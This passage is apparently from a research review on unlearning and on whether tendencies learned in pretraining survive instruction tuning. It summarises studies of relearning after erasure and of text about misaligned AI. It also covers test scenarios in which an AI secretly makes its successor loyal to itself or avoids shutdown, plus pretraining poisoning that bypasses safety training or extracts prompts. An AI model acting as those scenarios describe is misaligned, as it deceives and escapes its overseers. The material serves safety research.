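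Klochkov suspected that unlearning had damaged the model's general ability to answer questions, which would explain the fall in MMLU. When asked which three German nuclear plants had gone offline, one of his unlearned models gave part of one name, surrounded by nonsense. But general damage alone should have lowered the scores on the kept and forgotten articles by about the same amount, and the score on the kept articles fell by only 3.6 points. The unlearning had evidently affected the forgotten articles specifically, and training on unrelated requests undid most of that effect.

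Word-for-word recall hardly returned, with a recovery fraction of about 0.05. That might satisfy a developer who only wanted to stop the model from reprinting copyrighted articles. Perhaps the difference arises because instruction tuning trains a model to answer questions but not to continue news stories.

The experiment covers one method and one dataset, and it isn't entirely clear which model Klochkov tuned. He says the results come from a longer unlearning run, but that run averaged 24.8 on the forgotten articles, and the 40.2 fits a shorter run. The model had learned the articles in a short fine-tuning run, not in pretraining. That probably doesn't make the result too pessimistic, since Roger and Deeb found facts from pretraining harder to remove.

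### Narrower training can be enough

A second set of results on the same news task uses NPO as the unlearning method. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the unlearned model separately on six datasets, each for a single task such as arithmetic or judging film reviews. The last column gives the recovery fraction for the questions, calculated from the paper's scores.

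| Later training | Word-for-word recall | Questions about forgotten articles | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | |
| None, after NPO | 2.5 | 40.8 | |
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 3.6 | 44.1 | 0.15 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 32.5 | 48.6 | 0.34 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35.4 | 52.7 | 0.52 |
| Topics of news stories (AGNews) | 14.0 | 53.9 | 0.57 |
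| Spotting paraphrases (QQP) | 33.5 | 54.2 | 0.58 |
| Working out what a word refers to (WinoGrande) | 57.3 | 65.0 | 1.05 |

Training on sentiment data brought back very little, while training on WinoGrande brought back everything, including the word-for-word recall that had stayed low in Klochkov's experiment. The unlearning method and the later training both differ from his, so these results don't show why that recall returned here but not in his experiment. They do show that a developer can't predict how much will return just by knowing that the later data is unrelated to what was erased.

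Wang and colleagues tested unlearning in the instruction-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta using the hazardous biology questions in WMDP. RMU lowered the model's accuracy from 64% to 32%, but during later training it rose back to an average of 58% across the same six tasks and three measurement points. NPO lowered accuracy only to 48%, and it averaged 53% during later training. RMU therefore reduced accuracy more at first but lost far more of its effect.

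A few hundred ordinary instructions can also weaken an erasure. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) made models forget everything outside one chosen field, such as medicine. They trained each model to treat every possible next token in text it had generated as equally likely, while ordinary training on medical instructions preserved its ability in medicine. The system returned a fixed refusal if the model's predictions for a request were close to uniform. Across four small models, prompts worded to get round the safeguards succeeded at most 0.3% of the time in the medical versions.

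After further tuning on 400 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that their method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and they recommend it only for models that nobody will tune again. The 40% may overstate how much the Alpaca examples restored, because ordinary tuning can weaken refusals even in a model that hasn't undergone unlearning. In one of their models, training on medical instructions alone raised the success rate on a set of attacks from 18.1% to 60.3%. Even so, an erasure that 400 general examples can weaken this much has little chance of lasting through all of post-training.

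### Shared topics and shared wording

Benign relearning is the return of unlearned material after training on harmless data that doesn't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2024. Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then recovered the passage by training the model on general descriptions of the characters. Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn the business questions in MMLU, and the knowledge returned after training on other subjects, such as chemistry. According to Wang and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues (2024) found that training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the unlearned information.

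Hu's group later built a benchmark, BLUR, to test how much the topic of the later training data matters. It sorts that data into high, medium and low relevance, and its results suggested that more relevant data restores more of the erased knowledge. Yoon and colleagues found two problems with that comparison. The datasets differed in size, so one pass through each gave the models different amounts of training. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the score at the end of a pass could miss the peak. When they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and took the best score along the way, most of the difference disappeared. "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored Harry Potter trivia about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

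They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than the topic, and tested this on TOFU's invented authors. They unlearned ten authors from a Llama-2 chat model and focused on questions asking for an author's full name. They then tuned the model either on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, or on full-name questions about different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

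$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where d is the number of edits and |s| the length of a sentence. A score of 1 means that the sentences are identical. The full-name questions about other authors averaged 0.45 against the target questions, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

With all three unlearning methods that Yoon and colleagues tried, training on full-name questions restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the authors' lives. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the authors' lives restored nothing no matter how long training continued, but full-name questions about strangers restored the forgotten names within a few steps. The model couldn't have learned the forgotten names from questions about strangers, so those names must still have been in its weights.

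Counting character edits is a crude way to measure syntax, and two questions that begin "What is the full name of the author" share more than their grammar, since both require the model to produce a name. Unlearning may simply have damaged the model's ability to answer that kind of question, and a little training on similar questions may have restored it. Either way, the result is a problem for erasing before instruction tuning, because the tuning data contains questions in nearly every form a user might choose, and some will probably resemble the questions that used to elicit the erased facts.

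Yoon and colleagues propose paraphrasing the forget set into many different sentence forms before unlearning. They report that this reduces benign relearning, speeds up the forgetting and does less harm to the model's other abilities. A developer who plans to erase early could add this step with little extra work.

### Damage that later training repairs

Forgotten facts may return because later training repairs parts of the model that many facts share, as the example of the capitals suggested. Sondej and Yang measured how far the damage to those parts spreads in a small Llama model. Unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. More distant facts, such as what salt contains, were affected around a tenth as much or less. The effect on the same fact in other languages depended on how similar the words were. It was 54% in German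 and 48% in Spanish, but only 16% in Russian. A statement about the library being quiet wasn't affected.

Wang and colleagues' NPO results look as if later training repaired damage that affected both the kept and the forgotten articles. NPO had also lowered the score on the kept articles, from 55.2 to 36.3. Training on WinoGrande restored the most knowledge of both sets of articles, and sentiment training restored the least. The medical models from Sasaki's group had also lost a great deal of general ability, which would have left later training with plenty to repair. Klochkov's unlearning hardly affected the kept articles, though, so if later training repaired damage there too, it must have been damage to something the questions on those articles didn't test. The MMLU score fell and then fully recovered, which suggests that there was such damage.

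Sondej and Yang designed their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), to leave the shared parts alone. When a layer of the model trains, the change to its weights is the product of two sets of numbers, the activations coming into the layer and the gradients coming back from the loss. CIR removes whatever is common from both before multiplying them. For the activations, it first subtracts the part that points along the average activation m, and then the parts that point along the k directions in which activations vary most across the forget set:

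$$a' = a - (a\cdot \hat m)\,\hat m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

where m̂ is the average scaled to length 1 and the v's are those directions, known as principal components. The gradients go through the same procedure. Suppose, to simplify, that the activations for "The capital of France is" consist of a large part that appears with any capital and a small part that appears only with France. CIR discards the large part, so the update can act only through the small one and "Madrid" is mostly safe.

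The number of components doesn't need careful tuning. Sondej and Yang removed 24 from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and anything between 12 and 48 worked about equally well. MUDMAN, the earlier method from the same group, decided separately for each weight whether to allow an update. In the capitals example, this caused a third as much damage as intended forgetting. Blocking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix cut this to 5%. Removing directions reduces the damage further, because a single row or column often carries several unrelated ideas.

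They paired this with a loss applied inside the model's MLP blocks, the layers thought to store most facts. The loss reduces the overlap between each block's current output on the forget text and its original output, stopping once the overlap reaches zero. The whole procedure took about two seconds per biology fact on one GPU.

### The 0.1% rule

Sondej and Yang also looked for a way to predict which erasures last. They unlearned WMDP's computer security questions from Llama-3.1-8B in 50 runs, using many variants of CIR, and then retrained each model on related facts. They divided each run at the point where the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, which is almost no damage. Retraining usually undid the forgetting that came after that point, but it never raised accuracy above the level at that point, so the earlier forgetting lasted.

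If this holds generally, it gives developers a test they can run before any instruction tuning. It also explains why so many published erasures fail, since 0.1% is a very strict limit. Deeb and Roger had allowed the retain loss to rise by 5%. When Sondej and Yang applied the 0.1% limit to two older methods, neither lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than a percentage point, so they raised the limit for those methods to 3%.

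But the rule has a weak basis. They found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held in these 50 runs, and every run used some form of CIR on one subject. They report that CIR lowered post-retraining accuracy 80 times as much as the best older method in biology and 30 times as much in computer security. These ratios are large partly because the older methods barely lowered it.

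In a later comparison, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested CIR on the same model and subject. They unlearned all the facts in a set, retrained on 80% of them, and measured accuracy on the other 20%, where guessing gives 25%. MCU, in the table below, is their own method.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Recovery fraction | MMLU |
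|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | | | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 0.90 | 52.8% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 0.76 | 64.1% |
| MLP loss | 27.3% | 55.8% | 0.94 | 61.8% |
| MLP loss + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 0.82 | 60.4% |
| MLP loss + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 0.45 | 65.0% |
| MLP loss + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 0.18 | 64.7% |

CIR with the MLP loss, which Sondej and Yang recommend, roughly halved the recovery and left MMLU almost unchanged. But accuracy still rose by 17 points after retraining, even though the loss on general text had risen by only 0.1%. About five of those points only brought the model back up to chance. The rest are hard to reconcile with the rule, unless the loss had risen more on the retain set, which the rule uses, than on general text. A small increase in loss therefore seems to be a good sign that the erasure will survive, but it doesn't guarantee it.

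Some of the accuracy recovered through retraining may not reflect hazardous knowledge. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions the model got right more often after retraining, compared with 14% of the others they examined. The model may have become better at spotting that pattern, but the evidence is weak because the groups contained only 21 and seven questions.

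### Directions that are slow to recover

Xiao and colleagues explain the return of forgotten material by the directions in which unlearning moves a model's activations. Activations vary a lot along a few directions, the dominant components, and very little along thousands of others, the minor components. The team measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each direction and how much of that movement later retraining reversed. Unlearning by gradient ascent moved the activations mostly along the dominant components, where retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change. Changes along the minor components were smaller, but retraining reversed a smaller share of them.

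From a simplified, linear model of training they derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses along component k:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp\left(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If a certain amount of retraining reverses 90% of the change along a dominant component, it reverses only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

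Sondej and Yang make a similar point. Representations that many texts share also account for most of the variance, and CIR removes them from the update. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes them earlier, by stripping the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so only changes along the minor ones reduce the loss.

Adding MCU to RMU barely lowered accuracy after retraining, from 54.6% to 53.9%, and MMLU fell to 49.3%. Adding it to CIR and the MLP loss lowered accuracy after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6%. This may be because aiming the loss at minor components doesn't help much if the update still damages everything else, so CIR has to prevent that damage first.

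These experiments are closer to a developer's situation than Klochkov's in one respect, because Llama-3.1-8B is a base model that learned the hazardous facts in pretraining. But the later training used facts from the same subject rather than general instructions. A step of retraining on neighbouring facts is probably a harsher test than a step of instruction tuning, though instruction tuning exercises far more of the model, and neither study tried it.

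### Training an erasure to withstand fine-tuning

A different approach is to anticipate the later training while unlearning. MUDMAN and TAR do this by repeatedly retraining a copy of the model, which takes a lot of computing. Wang and colleagues use a cheaper substitute in their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU). They add a penalty to an ordinary unlearning loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) + \lambda\left(\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell(w\circ\theta; D)\right|_{w=1}\right)^{2}$$

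Here ℓ is the model's loss on some fine-tuning dataset D, and w is a dummy number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the model's outputs. The penalty is zero when a slight change in w would neither raise nor lower the loss on D. The hope is that such a model will change less when someone trains it on D, and so keep its erasure. This is a large assumption, since the penalty involves only one number and fine-tuning can change billions of weights, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

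Wang and colleagues found that one dataset was enough for the penalty. They used school mathematics problems and then tested the unlearned models on all six tasks. RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 32% with or without the penalty, but after further training accuracy averaged 35% with the penalty and 58% without it. With NPO and the penalty, accuracy was 44% both before and after further training. Using three datasets for the penalty gave slightly worse results than using one, perhaps because it is harder to satisfy several tasks at once. Using the forget set also worked less well, because the penalty then conflicted with the unlearning.

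The penalty seems to change the direction in which later training moves the weights. After plain NPO, fine-tuning partly reversed the weight changes made by unlearning. The cosine between the two movements was −0.41, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. With the penalty, the cosine was 0.09, so the movements were nearly perpendicular and fine-tuning no longer moved the weights back.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ILU and TAR both kept accuracy at about 30% after further training, compared with 39% for plain NPO and 72% for the original model. ILU took two hours, while TAR took more than five days. In a harder test, the researchers retrained Zephyr on part of the forget set. The ILU model's accuracy rose from 32% to 46%, while the plain RMU model's returned to the original 64%.

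ILU's erasure of news articles also held up well, though it was only partial. After the six kinds of further training, the ILU model scored between 44.1 and 50.0 on questions about the forgotten articles, while the NPO model reached 65.0 in the worst case. But ILU had forgotten less to begin with. It scored 47.0 right after unlearning, well above the 33.1 of a model that never saw the articles.

Both methods lowered the score on questions about the Harry Potter books to 0, and further training then raised it to between 31.6 and 38.0 with NPO and between 14.4 and 31.5 with ILU. According to Klochkov, a model that never read these books scores 28.9, so a score of 0 was too low and some increase was to be expected. The ILU model exceeded 28.9 in only one case, after training on mathematics, the same dataset the penalty had used.

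None of the six tasks resembles general instruction tuning, and the way the ILU models fail suggests that the difference could matter. Even after fine-tuning, one of them produced disconnected fragments of text when given the opening of a passage on the history of mRNA vaccines, a harmless subject. Training on arithmetic or film reviews doesn't involve writing about vaccines, but ordinary instruction data includes questions about them, and every good answer would train the model directly against this part of the erasure. A developer could leave such questions out, but the resulting assistant couldn't discuss vaccination.

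### A longer and broader round of training

Of these experiments, only Klochkov's unlearns material from a base model and then applies general instruction tuning. It includes no preference training or reinforcement learning, so it covers only the first part of a commercial model's post-training. The failure of circuit breaking in O'Brien's base models is consistent with Klochkov's result, but neither experiment used CIR, MCU or ILU, the methods whose erasures are most likely to last.

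The formula from Xiao and colleagues suggests why the length of post-training matters. It multiplies variance by the number of training steps, so a component with a hundredth of the variance recovers just as fully if training lasts a hundred times as long. Relearning tests are short, while a developer may tune on millions of examples. Xiao and colleagues argue that the minor components would resist even very long retraining, because updates from different examples tend to cancel out along them. This argument depends on the later data holding no consistent information about the erased facts. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic problems, but less so for instruction data in which some answers touch on the erased subject.

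The number of facts to erase is another obstacle. Sondej and Yang reported results on 112 questions in biology and 165 in computer security, and they expect real protection to require erasing orders of magnitude more facts. Even if the damage from each erasure is far below the 0.1% limit, thousands of erasures together could exceed it. Filtering and distillation don't face this problem in the same form, because in both, the final model starts from weights that never held the material.

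Durably erasing tendencies looks harder than erasing facts, at least with these methods. CIR treats anything common as irrelevant and leaves it alone, so it depends on the harmful facts being rare. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that this doesn't work for power-seeking or deceptiveness, because the representations behind such tendencies appear throughout ordinary text. Removing the common directions from the update would also remove the ones that encode the tendency, while keeping them would mean changing the directions that later training restores most easily. The durable results for tendencies, such as those of PEARL, come from intervening after instruction tuning.

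## Whether tendencies from pretraining survive instruction tuning

Erasing a tendency from the base model is worthwhile only if instruction tuning would not remove it anyway. Experiments can test whether a difference between models persists through tuning or whether one model's level of a tendency does. Suppose base model A deceives in 50% of test cases and base model B in 20%, and after identical post-training A deceives in 30% and B in 15%. The difference between them has persisted, though it has halved, but A's level of deception has not. These results do not prove that erasing deception from A would produce a model like B, because B may never have learned what would have to be erased from A. Most of the evidence comes from comparing models that learned different things from the start.

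### Four models with different text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to misbehave from text about AI that misbehaves. The web has plenty of such text, from novels about murderous computers to research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. A model predicting what an AI assistant would do may draw on this text, an effect that Tice and colleagues call self-fulfilling misalignment.

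The study compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The unfiltered model got ordinary text. For the filtered model, a word list was used to remove most documents about AI or hostile nonhuman minds, which cut the pretraining data by 9.3%. The other two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, amounting to about 1% of the data, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

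The test has 4,174 questions written by Claude Opus 4.5, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model must design its successor, and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The misaligned action always brings something useful for almost any goal, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. Every model answered each question in eight versions, which combined four wordings with both orders of the options. The synthetic documents included thousands about scenarios closely related to 2,671 of the questions, which were based on articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect extends beyond the scenarios the documents covered.

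Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the article questions, compared with 31% for the filtered model, 51% for the model with misaligned examples and 9% for the one with aligned examples. On the textbook questions, the figures were 40%, 22%, 40% and 6%, so the aligned documents had a large effect even on questions they didn't match, while the misaligned documents had no effect there. Random answers would score 50%, so the 45% and 51% scores may come partly from models that lean neither way.

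### The same models after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, with supervised tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Tice and colleagues tested them with several system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's request. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the article questions.

| Model | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, "You are an AI assistant" | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
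|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned examples added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Aligned examples added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

The difference between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned examples clearly persisted, going from 35.5 points before post-training to between 21.7 and 28.6 afterwards, depending on the system prompt. The advantage of filtering persisted less well, falling from 13.8 points to 9.6 with the "AI assistant" prompt and to 4.1 with no system prompt. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and Tice and colleagues trained each only once, so nobody knows how much two identical runs would differ, and a gap of four points could well be due to chance.

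After post-training, the unfiltered model's misalignment stayed close to its earlier level under the "AI assistant" prompt, while that of the model trained on misaligned examples fell by about half. The model trained on aligned examples became slightly more misaligned without a system prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their synthetic documents, which deal with deception and power-seeking, and the safety examples in the post-training data, which mostly deal with misuse, such as requests for toxic text or dangerous information.

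That mismatch limits what we can infer from the experiment about commercial assistants. Post-training that never targets a tendency is likely to leave much of it in place, and a developer worried about deception would presumably train against it directly. Tice and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning. For comparison, they tested three openly released assistants of about the same size. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, Llama-2 7B chose the misaligned action 18.8% of the time, OLMo-3 7B 13.3% and OLMo-2 7B 7.7%. OLMo-2 did slightly better than the model with aligned examples. The three assistants differed in both pretraining data and post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either, but a model can evidently score low without this kind of pretraining.

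Some other tendencies hardly persisted. Tice and colleagues gave the models a personality test that includes questions on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The base models differed on these three traits, and post-training removed most of the differences.

### When bad examples make a better assistant

The model with misaligned examples ended up better than the unfiltered one, which is the strangest result in the table. Before post-training, it was the worst of the four, at 51%. Afterward, it scored 21% with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, against 34% for the unfiltered model and 28% for the filtered one. It also did better than the unfiltered model with every other system prompt, and on the textbook questions too, so the choice of prompt can't explain the result.

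Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to correct later. They take the idea from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, who studied toxic language. A model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept i by its largest overlap with any other:

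$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i}\,|v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement close to 1, its direction nearly coincides with that of some other concept, and pushing the model away from toxicity will damage the other concept as well. In a tiny model with 12 patterns to represent in four dimensions, a pattern became less entangled as the training data included more examples of it.

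They then trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the mix. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so a shortage of it could not explain any harm. More 4chan data made the base models more toxic, but it also helped linear probes detect toxicity from the models' activations. The average gain in probe accuracy was small but statistically significant (p = 0.0002), and a few attention heads became especially good detectors.

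Li, Chen and colleagues corrected the model with inference-time intervention, which pushes the activations of the 30 best of those heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. With this correction, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data grew, then rose again at higher shares.

This supports the suggestion only indirectly. Inference-time intervention doesn't change the weights, while Tice and colleagues changed them with supervised tuning and DPO. Li, Chen and colleagues used those two methods as baselines, so the result doesn't show that toxic pretraining makes instruction tuning work better. A simpler possibility is that even the misaligned synthetic documents taught the model what an aligned choice would look like in such situations, because they explain why the AI chose one action and avoided the other. Post-training may then only have had to determine which kind of AI the model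 acted as.

Part of the improvement may also have happened before post-training. The model trained on misaligned examples chose the misaligned action much less often after the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though misaligned documents were as common in midtraining as before it. Tice and colleagues found no error in their set-up that would obviously explain this.

The result still somewhat weakens the case for unlearning before instruction tuning. The filtered model is close to what perfect unlearning of text about AI would produce, and after post-training it scored about 4 to 10 points better than the unfiltered model. Adding misaligned examples to the training data improved the score more, by 8 to 16 points. But before post-training, the filtered model scored 31% and the model with added misaligned examples scored 51%, where lower is better. A developer who chose between these two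 base models by score would have picked the filtered one and ended up with the worse assistant.

Erasing a model's concept of deception along with its inclination to deceive could thus make later correction harder. O'Brien's group saw a hint of this in an assistant trained without toxic text. If the explanation is right, developers should try to keep the concept and change only the inclination, which is hard to do with a forget set.

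Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Many of the aligned documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, so they still expose the model to the concept of misalignment. Filtering out other text about AI as well made little difference, lowering the tuned model's score from 9.3% to 7.3% with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt.

### Text added late in training

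Tice and colleagues also varied when they added the synthetic documents to training. Some models trained on them only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of base training. Others finished midtraining without them and then trained on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. Both groups trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth as many as the original models.

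| Examples | When added | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned | After midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
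| Misaligned | After midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

The paper concludes that adding aligned examples late in training captures most of the benefit of including them throughout. For midtraining, this depends on the system prompt. Aligned examples added in midtraining gave about four fifths of the improvement with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, but only about half with no system prompt. Adding the same examples after midtraining kept at least nine tenths of the improvement in both cases.

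Misaligned examples helped only when they ran through the whole of pretraining. When they were added late, the base models chose the misaligned action well over half the time, more than random answering would explain. After post-training, both of these models were still about nine points worse than the unfiltered model with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. The models that saw misaligned examples throughout pretraining also saw ten times as many, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference.

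The model that got aligned examples after midtraining comes closest to how a developer would do an early erasure. Tice and colleagues took a finished base model, changed its behaviour with a short extra round of training, and then applied full instruction tuning and DPO. The extra round lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 44.7% to 0.9%, and post-training raised it to 15.2% with no system prompt. If the extra round is treated as an erasure, the recovery fraction is about 0.33, or 0.19 with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. So a change to a tendency in an existing base model can largely survive post-training, at least when the change comes from training on 500 million tokens of good examples. Tice and colleagues did not try gradient ascent on bad examples, which is a very different kind of training.

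### Reverting to the base model's behaviour

The base model's tendencies might still resurface when somebody trains the assistant further. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models are elastic, meaning that they are hard to move away from what they learned in pretraining and quickly return to it when trained further.

Their theoretical argument compares the size of the datasets. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller set that taught the model to behave, and l the amount of new training data relative to D₂. If γ measures how badly the model fits each dataset, they derive

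$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

where Θ means "in proportion to". If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger, new training should spoil the model's fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in a row, where the same force stretches the weak one much further than the stiff one.

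One test of whether models resist tuning used three versions of a model saved during one round of supervised tuning. An earlier version was then trained on a later one's answers, and the later version on the earlier one's answers. Going back was easier, as measured by a lower training loss, in all 27 comparisons across three base models and three datasets, though some margins were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. An earlier version's answers may also be easier to predict, which would lower the loss without any pull towards the base model.

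To test whether models return to old behaviour, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The test was repeated with positive and then negative film reviews. Models tuned on more safe answers or positive reviews lost the trained behaviour faster at first, then more slowly. The early decline was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

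However, the second round of training pushed the models directly towards the bad behaviour, so it shows that good behaviour is easy to train away, not that models drift back by themselves. Tice and colleagues tested for drift by training their assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models' rates of misaligned choices stayed close to their post-training levels and did not return to those of their base models. But all four models showed emergent misalignment after short training on deliberately harmful data (bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips), and aligned examples in pretraining did not consistently prevent it.

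If Ji and colleagues are right, a safer base model gives the assistant safer behaviour to revert to. They recommend cleaning the pretraining data, though they consider it expensive. But their argument also applies to unlearning in the base model, which typically uses very little data compared with pretraining. Later training should therefore undo the unlearning about as easily as it undoes good behaviour, and the base model's old tendency would return.

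However, data volume alone can't predict which tendencies will last, because the order of training also matters. The derivation leaves out order by treating the model as if it had learned all the data together. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, the same 500 million aligned tokens left the tuned model at 24.2% when they came during midtraining and at 15.2% when they came after it.

### A value that washed out

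The effect of a much smaller intervention on a different value seems to have disappeared. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 3,000 synthetic documents, such as policy reports, that link being a helpful and honest AI with caring about animals. The trained model scored 77% on 26 questions about animal welfare, graded by a language model. A model trained on questions and compassionate answers instead scored only 40%, but it was trained on far less relevant text, about 0.19 million tokens compared with 5.12 million.

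Brazilek and Tidmarsh report in their abstract that the documents' advantage was gone after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. They also write, in their list of contributions, that the effect survives conventional fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The abstract's result is probably safer to rely on because it is more specific and less favourable to their method.

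The most obvious of the many differences between the two experiments is size. Even in their smallest version, Tice and colleagues used about 100 times as much synthetic text, and their effect lasted through more than two million conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used LoRA and started at least some of their comparisons from the instruction-tuned Llama, which had already been through a good deal of post-training before they trained it on their documents. An ordinary unlearning run is much closer in size to Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment. A developer who hopes to change a tendency in the base model should probably expect the change to fade unless the intervention is large.

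### Biases that depend on the base model

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested where a milder kind of tendency, cognitive bias, comes from. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each separately on two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan. If biases come from pretraining, models with the same base should have similar biases, whereas if they come from the instructions, models tuned on the same set should. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, because chance alone can shift a model's biases.

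They tested 32 biases by asking each question with and without something that ought to make no difference. In one test of anchoring, the neutral version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether it should be more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score between −1 and 1. Each model then has a list of scores, and the researchers measured how well the lists fell into groups. One of their measures, the silhouette score, is for each model

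$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where a is its average distance to the models in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. An average near 1 means tight, separate groups, and one near 0 means that they overlap.

Grouping the models by base model gave a score of 0.104, while grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, hardly above the 0.014 for random groups. The base model evidently mattered more, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer to one another than to the rest, so the title "Planted in Pretraining" is rather strong for this result.

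OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pretraining data from that of the model's design. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had tuned, which makes it less likely that a peculiarity of T5 explains the whole pattern.

In one test of belief bias, instruction tuning brought out a bias that the base models barely showed, and the base model influenced its direction. The test measured whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is. The base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the tuned models kept the direction associated with their base model.

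Itzhak and colleagues take this as a reason to intervene during pretraining, but it poses a problem for unlearning. A developer who tested the base model for belief bias would have found nothing to erase. They could discover the bias only by tuning a copy first, and unlearning would then have to target whatever hidden property of the base model had produced it.

### Harmful behaviour that an attacker plants

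It is easiest to show that harmful pretraining data has lasting effects when someone adds the data deliberately. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on data containing an attacker's documents, then applied supervised tuning and DPO to make them helpful and harmless. They tried four attacks, which aimed to make the model useless, change its beliefs, bypass its safety training, or make it reveal its prompt.

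When the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data, three of the four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training. The attack that makes a model useless needed only 0.001%, or 10 million tokens in every trillion. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites a second study, by Souly and colleagues, in which planted behaviours also survived both stages.

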